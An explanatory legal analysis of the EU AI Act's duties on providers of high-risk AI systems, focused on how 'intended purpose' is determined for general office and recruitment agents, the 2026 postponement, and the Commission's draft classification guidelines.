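# Obligations on AI providers to keep deployed systems within their intended purpose and risk controls

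## Who is a provider, and what the law asks of one

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a few uses of AI and leaves most others alone or requires only transparency about them. It classes some systems as high-risk and places most of the obligations for these on the company that puts the system on the market. That company must state what the system is for, control the risks of that use and of the misuse it can foresee, and be able to show that the controls work.

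For example, a company might sell a recruitment agent that an employer connects to the inbox where job applications arrive. The agent reads each application, scores it against the vacancy, ranks the candidates and emails each one an interview invitation or a rejection. The company pays for access to a language model that a large AI developer trained, and it built the rest of the product itself: the instructions to the model, the link to the employer's email and calendar, and the screen where a recruiter sees the ranking.

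Three businesses are involved in this product, and each has a different legal role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the official definitions. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The recruitment company is therefore the provider of the agent, even though someone else trained the model. The employer is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority and for professional purposes. The AI developer is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products. The Act covers these models in a separate chapter, with different duties.

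The high-risk duties attach to AI systems. A system is the working whole that people use, and the model is its trained component. Article 3(1) defines a system broadly, as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. It makes no difference where the recruitment company is based. Under Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints as it now stands, the Act covers anyone who markets a system in the Union, and also providers and deployers abroad if the system's output is used in the Union.

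An employer that commissions its own agent and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer. Under Article 25, a business also becomes the provider if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but once the high-risk duties start to apply, in December 2027 at the earliest, it will have to give the new provider adequate technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and grant it targeted access for testing. These obligations will not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. From the same date, the article will also require the recruitment company and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access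 the company needs to comply, since it would otherwise be responsible for a component it cannot inspect.

### A law built like product safety

The Act follows a method that the EU has used for decades on machinery, toys and medical devices. The law sets general essential requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems, and standards bodies work out the technical detail. For AI, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for standardisation, working at the Commission's request. Their standards are voluntary, but once the Official Journal has cited a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, and an authority that disagrees has to rebut that presumption.

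Before selling a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that it meets the requirements. If it does, the provider signs a declaration and applies the CE marking. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring how the system performs, and national market surveillance authorities can demand the documents, order corrections and force the system off the market.

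For many products, an independent organisation called a notified body carries out or checks the assessment, but for most AI systems that are high-risk because of their use, the provider does the assessment alone. Among these systems, only biometric ones, such as remote face recognition, currently require a notified body, according to recital 43 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The recruitment company will therefore assess its own agent, and the first outsider to read the file may be an authority that has already received a complaint.

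The AI Act defines risk in the usual way, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. But it makes a large addition to the method it borrows from machinery safety, because the harms it covers include damage to fundamental rights, such as discrimination against a group of applicants, as well as injury. It is much harder for a standards committee to specify how unequal a ranking of candidates may be than to specify the gap between a guard and a blade, and there is no long engineering tradition to draw on.

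The requirements and the provider's obligations stand in Articles 8 to 17:

- Article 8: the system must meet the requirements that follow, judged by its intended purpose and the state of the art.
- Article 9: the provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life.
- Article 10: the data for training, validation and testing must meet quality criteria, which include examination for bias.
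- Article 11: the provider must draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it current.
- Article 12: the system must be able to log events automatically.
- Article 13: deployers must receive instructions that let them understand the output and use it properly.
- Article 14: people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it runs.
- Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must reach an appropriate level.
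- Article 16: the provider must see to the formalities, among them the conformity assessment, the CE marking and registration, and must correct a system that falls short.
- Article 17: the provider must have a documented quality management system.

### Two routes to high-risk status

These duties apply only to systems that count as high-risk. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts with whether the product is an AI system and what its intended purpose is, meaning the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An AI system can then count as high-risk by either of two routes, both set out on the Commission's *Article 6* page.

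One way an AI system can be high-risk is through existing product law. The system must be a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws must also require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. The Commission's usual example is an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. The 2026 amendments narrowed this route. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Software that only assists users or improves performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendments also removed machinery from the main regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for AI to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

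The other route is the list of sensitive uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, credit, policing, migration and employment. Recruitment is on the list, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. A provider can still argue that a listed system is exempt under Article 6(3), which applies if the system poses no significant risk of harm and is intended only to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect deviations from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

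The recruitment company probably could not use the last of these exemptions by arguing that its ranking merely prepares the recruiter's decision. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act takes the term "profiling" from data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Scoring candidates fits that description closely. An agent that also sends the rejections is, in any case, doing much more than preparing a decision. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its assessment before sale, register the system, and give the assessment to an authority on request.

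### Agents have no category of their own

None of these definitions uses the word "agent". In everyday use it means a system that plans steps, uses software tools and changes things outside itself with little human involvement. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from its service desk for the Act, acknowledges that people use the term inconsistently and that it has no legal definition. Its working view is that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and is an AI system because it usually has an interface. It concludes that the existing definitions of system and model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", and that the rules for both apply.

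A helpdesk answer does not bind courts, and the Commission describes its own thinking on agents as preliminary, but the conclusion is sound because the text of Article 3(1) supports it. The article refers to varying levels of autonomy and to decisions that influence virtual environments, which fairly describes software that reads an inbox and sends emails. In April 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, placed agents mainly under the rules for general-purpose systems and generative AI, while the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). But a general-purpose AI system, one built on a general-purpose model and able to serve many purposes, is still an AI system, and it is high-risk if it meets the test in Article 6.

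The phrase "Agentic AI" entered the Act in July 2026, in a new Annex XIV. It appears under "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes describing which technologies a notified body is competent to assess. The code creates no duty for anyone who sells an agent. The recruitment agent is high-risk because it is used for recruitment, and a simple scoring program with almost no autonomy would be in the same class if used for the same purpose. Whether the duties apply to a system that acts across many uses is a separate question from whether they can contain it, since they were written for systems with one stated use.

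### What applies now, and what does not yet

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. The EU postponed both dates through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council adopted its decision on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release records 423 votes for, 57 against and 174 abstentions. Secondary sources disagree about the adoption date, and the Parliament's own research service wrongly gives 29 May.

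| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff AI literacy, eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models, rules on notified bodies, governance, most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, most remaining provisions, enforcement of the rules already applicable |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators marketed before August 2026 |
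| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

The high-risk duties do not apply before December 2027, so no authority or court has yet judged a provider under them. Current explanations of what Article 9 or Article 14 requires of an agent are based on the text of the law, guidance, draft standards, and experience with other products.

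The recruitment company still has obligations in the meantime. Because its agent writes to people, the company must design it so that candidates learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It must also comply with the Act's prohibitions. The Commission's service desk points especially to the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and adds that compliance may require safeguards in the agent's design. Data protection law also applies in full.

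Some high-risk systems will also remain exempt after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on sale before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Recital 39 extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model, provided that the first unit was lawfully on the market before that date. An agent launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for as long as its provider makes no significant design changes. This gives the provider a reason to avoid such changes, even though this kind of software usually improves every few weeks. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

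### Was the delay necessary?

The legislators' reasons, given in the recitals, were that the standards and the national authorities were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates. Hanane Taidi, head of the TIC Council, the association of testing and certification companies, said in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that many member states had failed to designate their authorities by August 2025. Without these authorities, no conformity assessment body could obtain notified status, and Taidi said "the system cannot fully function".

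That second argument is strong for a maker of surgical robots and weaker for the recruitment company, which needs no notified body. The company lacked the standards, but these are voluntary, so it could have tried to comply using the text of the law alone, at higher cost and without any presumption that it had complied. The legislators accordingly wrote in Recital 40 of a jeopardised start and a significant rise in costs, but did not call compliance impossible.

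Critics attack the delay from two sides. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, drawing on a joint analysis with other European civil-society organisations, argues that the Commission should have worked on guidance, resources, enforcement and timely standards instead of reopening a settled law before some of its main safeguards applied. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (September 2026) that postponement leaves the faults in its design untouched. The same standards are meant to serve healthcare, policing and education, so one that works in healthcare may mean almost nothing in another field. Few notified bodies can assess a product under several EU laws at once, and merging the procedures does not create more of them. The division of work between national authorities and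 the AI Office also remains unclear. On this view, a provider that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new date arrives.

Raposo's verdict that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" goes too far for products under Annex I. The European Union's amending regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component and removed machinery, which changes who falls under the main regime. It also gave the Commission the power to disapply requirements that duplicate equally protective product law. The criticism is much fairer for Annex III systems. The regulation left Articles 8, 9 and 12 to 16 unchanged, and its changes to Articles 10, 11 and 17 mostly rearrange the rules on sensitive data and reduce paperwork for smaller firms. The recruitment company has sixteen more months to meet nearly the same duties. By October 2026 one of the awaited standards,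 on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

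## How the law decides what a system is intended for

When a company sells a recruitment agent, the product's purpose is clear from its name. Providers describe many office agents more vaguely, for example as an assistant for any task in any department, and a customer may use the same agent to summarise meeting minutes and to rank job applicants. Whether the provider has the high-risk duties depends on the agent's intended purpose.

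Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's page of definitions, defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the "specific context and conditions" of that use. This purpose is determined by what the provider says in its instructions, sales and promotional material, statements and technical documentation. Compliance is also judged against this purpose. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a provider that describes the purpose loosely lacks a clear standard to test against.

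### Whose intention counts, and what shows it

Only the provider's intention counts, not that of the buyer or the company that trained the underlying model. The definition ties this intention to material the provider has supplied, so an authority need not find out what the provider's managers privately had in mind. If the provider advertised the product to recruiters, recruitment is an intended use, even if the managers hoped recruiters would not use it.

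Of the listed materials, instructions for use are for the deployer, brochures and demonstration videos are for buyers, and the technical documentation is mainly for authorities. "Statements" probably includes a sales call or a keynote speech, though no court has yet ruled on the word in this Act. The definition does not rank these materials, so a narrow purpose in the technical file does not cancel a broad one on the website. It covers only information from the provider, so if an independent reseller invents and advertises a new use, that use is not attributed to the provider unless the provider supplied the reseller's text.

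The list in Article 3(12) omits terms of service, even though companies usually ban particular uses in them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count them anyway, along with contracts and usage policies. That is reasonable, because the provider supplies these documents too. But a provider that excludes a use only in its terms of service is relying on a document that the article does not name.

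A provider can narrow a system's intended purpose by specifying the context and conditions of use. For example, Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons. According to the European Commission, a system that assesses companies from their balance sheets and financial statements falls outside this category as long as the provider does not intend it to evaluate anyone's personal finances. The same software would be high-risk if the provider did not set that limit.

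Making human review a condition of use does not have this effect. The European Commission considers that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose or the area it serves, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems rather than exempting systems that have it. A provider can cite human involvement only as evidence that the system's own task is minor, which matters for the exemptions in Article 6(3). The provider must also classify the system before selling it, whether or not anyone has used it yet, and one listed use among many is enough to make the system high-risk.

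### What the Commission's draft adds

Article 6(5) required the European Commission to issue guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and published a draft on 19 May. Businesses could comment until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The software vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. None appears to have come out by the start of December, so the draft's wording may still change.

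Adoption would not make the guidelines law. The European Commission acknowledges in paragraph 6 that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls them a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach, which national market surveillance authorities are expected to follow. A provider that disagrees with the guidelines should expect to defend its reading before an authority, and perhaps later in court.

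In paragraphs 10 to 13, the European Commission distinguishes a system's intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside it. The Commission asks providers to describe the envisaged use and the system's functions unambiguously, and to describe each context of use if there are several. Providers make the assessment themselves, under the supervision of the market surveillance authorities, and can take doubtful cases to those authorities or to the Commission's service desk.

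Paragraph 12 is the important one for agents, and it contains a rule about breadth and a rule about contradiction. The breadth rule applies when the provider's materials describe a system as "broadly applicable" across many contexts and functions, and fail to set consistent limits or to rule out high-risk uses. The European Commission then deems the intended purpose to include high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk. The Commission says this applies "in particular" where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

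Under the contradiction rule, a provider cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its examples, product positioning or overall presentation effectively promote those uses. The European Commission wants providers to describe limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all their materials. A clause that merely forbids "any use that is high-risk under the AI Act" would probably not be concrete enough, because a customer would have to study Annex III to find out which uses are forbidden.

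Smith (2026) reads the breadth rule as his title states it, *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, and observes that this upsets assumptions some people had made about general-purpose assistants. Elsewhere in the draft, however, the European Commission indicates that capability alone is not meant to make a system high-risk. In a footnote about software for judging tender offers, it writes that such a system does not become high-risk just because it is theoretically capable of evaluating an offer from a self-employed person, provided it does not in fact select or exclude the person instead of the proposal.

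### Exemptions for minor tasks

If the intended purpose does include a use listed in Annex III, the provider can still try to meet one of the four conditions for exemption in Article 6(3). The European Commission illustrates them with these cases:

- Narrow procedural task: a system may sort school applications by the grade applied for. It may not score them or label documents "useful" and "less useful".
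- Improving finished human work: a system may flag contradictions in a completed report. It may not put forward a substantially different answer, or change anyone's legal or economic position.
- Detecting departures from earlier decision patterns: a system may compare officials' completed decisions with past ones. A person must properly review any discrepancy before it changes a decision.
- Preparing for an assessment: a system may give a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions. It may not recommend an outcome for the particular applicant.

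A system is exempt if it meets any one of these conditions, with no further test of whether it is dangerous. But the European Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and it always interprets them in light of whether the system materially influences a decision. Osborne Clarke warns that the exemptions may be narrower than many providers expect.

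A system that profiles people gets no exemption. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, since it need not involve any judgement about them. The European Commission gives the example of a system that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions. It can be exempt if it works on anonymised data, but not if it evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. In that case the people profiled are the recruiters, although Annex III lists recruitment to protect applicants.

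A provider that claims an exemption should state in its documented assessment the system's intended purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition applies and why, and why the system does no profiling. Customers can check the claim in the EU database where the provider registers the system.

### When several systems act together

The European Commission treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision (paragraph 75). This includes agentic systems whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. For example, one component of an agent might read CVs, another extract qualifications, a third compare them with the vacancy, and a fourth write to the applicants. Each component might look harmless alone, but the provider cannot argue that each deserves its own exemption. Functions that are genuinely separable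 and do not contribute to the decision may still be treated separately (paragraph 76).

The European Commission returns to this point in paragraph 90, in much broader terms. It says a system cannot use an Article 6(3) exemption if it belongs to a complex system that influences an individual decision in a high-risk use, or if it is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". The second condition does not mention a high-risk purpose, so read literally, it would deny the exemptions to every component of every agent, however trivial its task.

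The narrower wording of paragraph 75 is a much better reading of the Act. The Act withholds the exemptions from systems that profile people but has no similar rule for agents. It also lets the Commission add, change or delete the conditions only by delegated act, a formal procedure that non-binding guidelines cannot replace. The draft's examples also support this reading. The European Commission exempts a system that connects to a company's calendar, proposes interview slots, sends reminders and arranges for accessibility needs, which is already a modest agent. Paragraph 90 may be careless drafting. Its cross-reference leads to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, not linked systems.

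### An office agent, one fact at a time

Suppose a firm sells businesses an office agent that works through their mail, shared folders and calendars. Its terms of service and user manual forbid use in recruitment. Its website lists twelve office tasks, none of them in Annex III. The website also has a video in which the agent reads sixty CVs and gives a manager the five best candidates.

This agent is high-risk. The video is promotional material, so under Article 3(12) the use it shows is part of the agent's intended purpose. Under the contradiction rule, the ban in the terms does not change that. No exemption is available, because picking out the best people from their CVs involves evaluating them, which is profiling.

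If the provider removed only the video, the agent would probably no longer be high-risk. The website describes specific tasks, and the manual and terms rule out recruitment. A strict authority could object that the website doesn't repeat this exclusion, since the Commission wants limits stated in all the materials, but none of the remaining materials promote using the agent for recruitment.

If the website had the slogan "any task, any team" instead of a list of tasks, it would be unclear whether the agent is high-risk. The slogan is broad enough to cover ranking CVs, but the manual forbids that use. An authority following the draft could well call the agent high-risk because the limits are not coherent. A court that looked only at Article 3(12) might prefer the manual, which is more specific and is the document meant to tell customers what the product is for.

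If the manual and the terms do not include the ban, the agent is high-risk under the draft's breadth rule, even though no document mentions recruitment. The dispute over the draft is about this case.

The firm could also return to the original product, keep its ban and list of tasks, and change only what the video shows. The results below follow the European Commission's draft examples and, for agents, the narrower reading in paragraph 75.

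| What the video shows | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ranks CVs, and a recruiter approves or overrides each ranking | Yes | Human review does not change the purpose |
| It files CVs in a searchable database, without scores | No, exempt | The task is limited and does not affect selection |
| It proposes interview times to candidates whom a recruiter chose | No, exempt | The task is purely logistical |
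| It ranks CVs and then books interviews with the top five | Yes | The linked actions serve one high-risk purpose |
| It drafts a job description from qualifications that the recruiter supplies | No, exempt | It does not meaningfully influence who can succeed |
| It decides which qualifications the job needs, then drafts the description | Yes | It shapes the selection criteria |
| It helps an employee improve her own CV for another job | No | The candidate controls the use, outside the employer's selection process |
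| It assigns work to staff according to their past response times | Yes | Annex III also lists task allocation based on individual behaviour |

Firms that think only of hiring can easily overlook the last row. An office agent has access to data showing who answers mail quickly and who misses deadlines, and a manager may well want to use it. A ban on using the agent for recruitment does not cover that use.

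The exempt rows hide a difficulty. The conditions in Article 6(3) refer to a system that "is intended to perform" a narrow or preparatory task, while this agent performs a dozen tasks and only one of them touches Annex III. The sensible approach is to judge the listed use and ignore the invoices and the travel bookings, but the draft does not spell this out. (On the CV database it is muddled in another way: it calls the task narrow and procedural, then cites the point of Article 6(3) that covers preparatory tasks.)

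A provider may also give different customers different permissions. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, published before the draft, Luca Bertuzzi asks what would happen if OpenAI banned CV screening in ChatGPT for everyone except a few high-value clients. One could argue that these are separate systems with separate purposes, since it would be disproportionate to burden the other customers. The argument is stronger if the provider sells a separate edition with its own manual and technical file. The draft does not specifically address this situation.

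If the firm's materials don't present CV ranking as a use of its product and a customer uses it to rank CVs anyway, the product's classification stays the same, but the customer may become the provider of a high-risk system.

### The same question in medical-device law

The AI Act took the concept of intended purpose from EU product law, where the most useful disputes have been about medical devices. The EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation defines it in nearly the same way, by the information the manufacturer supplies on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales materials or statements, and in the clinical evaluation. The directive it replaced had a shorter version of this definition, and the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that directive in two judgments relevant to the office agent.

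*Brain Products v BioSemi*, decided in November 2012, was a dispute between two companies that sell equipment for recording human brain activity. Brain Products wanted to stop BioSemi from selling its ActiveTwo system without certification as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use, and that the possibility of turning it into a diagnostic device did not make it one. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice whether equipment for investigating a physiological process needs a medical purpose to count as a medical device. The EU Court held that it does, so the law cannot require certification as a medical device for a product that its manufacturer did not conceive for medical purposes. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, sports equipment that measures how organs function without any medical use would need certification for no good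 reason.

In *Snitem*, decided in December 2017, Philips and a French trade association challenged a French rule that required national certification of programs that help doctors prescribe. The Court held that a program which uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device in respect of that function, even though it never acts on the body. Use in a medical setting was not enough, because the manufacturer had to define a specifically medical purpose for the program. A program that only stores or transmits records would not qualify. Where a program contains several modules, only those that meet the definition need the CE marking.

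These judgments help the makers of general assistants up to a point. *Brain Products* is strong authority that a product is not intended for a use merely because it is capable of it, and it would protect the provider of an office agent who consistently described other uses. But BioSemi denied any medical purpose, whereas a provider that advertises "any task, any team" has made a claim about its product, and the Court has not decided whether a claim to do everything includes each regulated use. In *Snitem*, the Court looked at functions, and its distinction between storing a record and evaluating a patient closely resembles the Commission's distinction between filing a CV and scoring it. The Court's solution for modules is harder to apply to an agent that runs on one language model, because the user may request a ranking of applicants by typing a sentence, and there is no module to certify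 separately.

US law allows a wider range of evidence. Under 21 CFR 801.4, the Food and Drug Administration's rule on devices, intended use means the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Evidence of that intent can include their claims and advertising, the product's design, and the circumstances in which they distribute it. Use for a purpose that they neither label nor advertise can also be evidence if they know about it. In 2021 the agency added a limit. If it has already authorised a device, or exempted it from premarket notification, the firm's knowledge that health care providers use it for something else is not enough on its own to prove that the firm intends that use.

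The Commission's reference to what is feasible and foreseeable "given the system's functionalities and capabilities" fits this American rule better than the European definition. Under Article 3(12), product design and the circumstances of sale matter only to the extent that the provider describes them in its own documents.

### The dispute over the draft presumption

Supporters of the breadth and contradiction rules can point out that some providers of general-purpose systems were already adding terms that forbade high-risk uses to reduce their regulatory risk, as CEE Legal Matters reports. If such a clause were always enough, a provider could market and sell its system to employers while leaving them to carry the high-risk duties. The draft requires the provider either to accept those duties or to actually stop selling the system for high-risk uses.

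Opponents of the breadth rule hold that it catches nearly every general assistant, because buyers value such products for their many uses. Before the draft appeared, Dessislava Savova, a partner at Clifford Chance, had set out the legal basis for this view. She told CEE Legal Matters that a provider could argue it had merely not prevented a high-risk use, rather than designed its system specifically for one. Being caught by the rule also has heavy consequences. Because the rule refers to high-risk uses in general, a provider may have to work out whether it has intended exam grading and credit scoring as well as CV ranking, and then test its product for each.

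Article 3(12) firmly supports the contradiction rule. It lists promotional and sales materials alongside the instructions, and nothing in it lets a disclaimer override an advertisement. Requiring consistency across all materials is not much stricter than the Act, because blog posts and sales decks are promotional statements, which the definition already covers. A large company may still find it burdensome to check them all for a stray example of CV ranking.

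The breadth rule is harder to defend, and the case for it depends on what the provider has claimed. A company that promises its system will handle any task in any department has specified a very wide use, and it has little reason to object if an authority takes the promise literally. Other companies just describe a capable assistant, give a few harmless examples, and don't mention recruitment. Article 3(12) requires a use that the provider has "specified", and failing to exclude a use is a weak way of specifying it.

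The reference to foreseeability is the least convincing part of the Commission's rule. The Act uses reasonable foreseeability to define misuse, which is by definition outside the intended purpose. If a use became intended because it was foreseeable, the category of foreseeable misuse would cover little. The Commission does not go that far, because in its rule broad presentation comes first and foreseeability is an additional factor. But an authority that relied mainly on foreseeability would contradict Article 3(13) and the distinction the Commission draws in paragraph 10 of the same draft.

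Article 25(1)(c) also poses some difficulty for the draft. It covers anyone who turns a system into a high-risk one by changing its intended purpose, and it expressly includes general-purpose systems that have "not been classified as high-risk". The legislators therefore assumed that some general-purpose systems would not be high-risk. The draft is compatible with that assumption, because a system with consistent exclusions would still fall outside the high-risk category, but the phrase would apply to far fewer products. On the other side, CEE Legal Matters points to an article on supervision, which requires authorities to cooperate when they suspect non-compliance in a general-purpose system with at least one possible high-risk use. That article governs who investigates and does not establish that such a system is high-risk.

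The drafting history slightly favours opponents of the breadth rule. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed applying adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses, unless the provider had excluded all such uses in good faith. The breadth rule has much the same effect as this provision, which the final Act omits. The omission is modest evidence at best, because the negotiators replaced the proposal with a chapter on general-purpose models and may have thought that this dealt with the problem.

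A court that followed the wording closely would probably uphold the contradiction rule, but apply the breadth rule only to providers that advertise unlimited use, not to those that are silent. General assistants would then avoid high-risk classification more often than the Commission's draft suggests. A careful provider can also avoid it under the draft, but must exclude the listed uses by name and keep its marketing consistent with that exclusion. Even if the provider can then see from its usage records that many customers rank job applicants with the product, the intended purpose under Article 3(12) is still the one specified in the provider's documents.

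## What a provider must do about use outside the intended purpose

The EU AI Act does not require providers of most AI products to stop customers from using them for an unintended purpose, such as ranking job applicants, even if the provider learns of it. The Act's articles on risk management, instructions, corrective action and customers' conduct cover only high-risk systems. If a provider has kept its office agent out of that category by consistently excluding recruitment, those articles do not require it to design the agent to prevent recruitment use or to check for it.

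Providers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III will have more to do from December 2027. The Act clearly requires them to describe the limits of use. It also requires them to do some design work against foreseeable misuse, though the wording is untidy. It leaves most of the policing of how the system is used to the deployer.

### Describing the limits

The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. The provider must state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy it has tested and the human oversight measures. It must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstance, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. If the company behind the recruitment agent expects recruiters to approve rankings in bulk without opening the applications, it must explain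 the risks of doing so in the instructions.

Article 13 does not expressly require a list of forbidden uses. Under a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, however, deployers should learn about "intended and precluded uses" from the instructions. Recitals help to interpret an article but cannot add duties to it. Still, providing only warnings is risky. If the manual warns that scores are less reliable for internal promotions but does not rule out that use, an employer could reasonably conclude that promotions are part of the intended purpose.

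Colorado's 2024 statute on high-risk AI came closer to requiring such a list. As enacted, it required developers to give deployers a general statement of the reasonably foreseeable uses and the known harmful or inappropriate uses, with documentation on how to use the system and how not to. The legislature postponed the start to 30 June 2026 while lawmakers argued about replacing the statute, so its wording is more useful for drafting than for determining current duties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires a company offering "high-impact" AI, which includes hiring and loan screening, to tell users in advance that the AI is high-impact, manage the risks, arrange human supervision and explain results as far as is technically feasible. The Act itself does not require a statement of harmful uses like Colorado's.

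### Designing against foreseeable misuse

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The European Parliament's earlier wording, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined misuse relative to the purpose "as indicated in instructions for use". The final text dropped those words, so a use that the provider advertises is not misuse even if the instructions forbid it.

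The definition makes no exception for misuse that the provider has prohibited. If recruiters will predictably ignore a ban, the misuse is still foreseeable and the provider must include it in its risk assessment.

Article 9(2)(b) requires the provider to estimate and evaluate these risks, but it is less clear that the provider must do anything about them. Article 9(2)(d) requires risk management measures to address the risks identified under point (a), which concerns only use in accordance with the intended purpose. On a literal reading, the provider must study misuse and warn about it, but need not build anything to prevent it.

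That reading is probably too narrow. Article 9 also requires the system's overall residual risk to be acceptable, which a provider can hardly judge while ignoring misuse it expects. The European Commission's *Recital 65* page refers to "identifying and implementing" mitigation measures for foreseeable misuse, which makes sense only if providers must take some. The recital adds that these measures should not require "specific additional training for the high-risk AI system", although it encourages providers to consider such training. The phrase most naturally means training the model, for example to refuse certain requests. Permissions, filters and confirmation steps are not training, so the recital does not excuse a provider from using them.

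How much the provider must do then depends on what is proportionate. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading foreseeable misuse and acceptable residual risk together with an older principle of safety regulation, that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. On that approach, the recruitment company would find it hard to justify relying on the manual alone to prevent bulk rejections, because it could easily make the agent wait until a recruiter has opened each application. It could do little to stop a recruiter from copying the ranking into a spreadsheet and consulting it a year later for a different vacancy, so a written limit on that use would be reasonable.

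### Where the Act expressly requires technical measures

A provider cannot rely only on a written ban to stop people from using its system to generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. The new Article 5(1a), now in force, prohibits AI that generates such material and applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. A provider violates it by selling a system intended for this purpose. A provider also violates it if the system lacks reasonable and adequate technical safety measures to reliably prevent such material, and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that can be obtained without significant technical modification.

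Recital 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives examples of suitable measures, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. It also lists usage restrictions, but Article 5(1a) requires technical measures as well as other safeguards. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so they need not work every time. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, including ways around its safeguards.

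The regulation that contains this requirement left Article 9 unchanged, which suggests the legislators did not think Article 9 already required a technical block against every foreseeable misuse. No article prescribes a particular block for other misuse of a high-risk system. The provider may rely on a written limit if the remaining risk is acceptable. If that risk is not acceptable and a feasible design measure would reduce it, the provider must build that measure or something equally effective.

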